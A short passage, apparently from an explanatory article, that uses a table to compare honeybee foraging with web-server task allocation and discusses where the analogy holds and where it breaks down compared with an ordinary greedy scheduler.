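| What information is available? | A bee's own patch and the dances she meets | A server's own queue and the notes it reads | The whole map |
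| Does changing tasks take time? | Yes, often several trips | Yes, about five minutes | No |
| Can the group split between options? | Yes | Yes | No, it needs one tour |

Such close matches may be uncommon. "We lucked out with the bees and web hosting," said Tovey, whose attempt with highway traffic had failed. The match is also looser than the table suggests, because a hosting company can collect information from all its servers. The greedy method does this and could earn more than the bee method when demand was steady. Even a close analogy therefore has to be tested against an ordinary scheduler, under the kind of demand the system will face.
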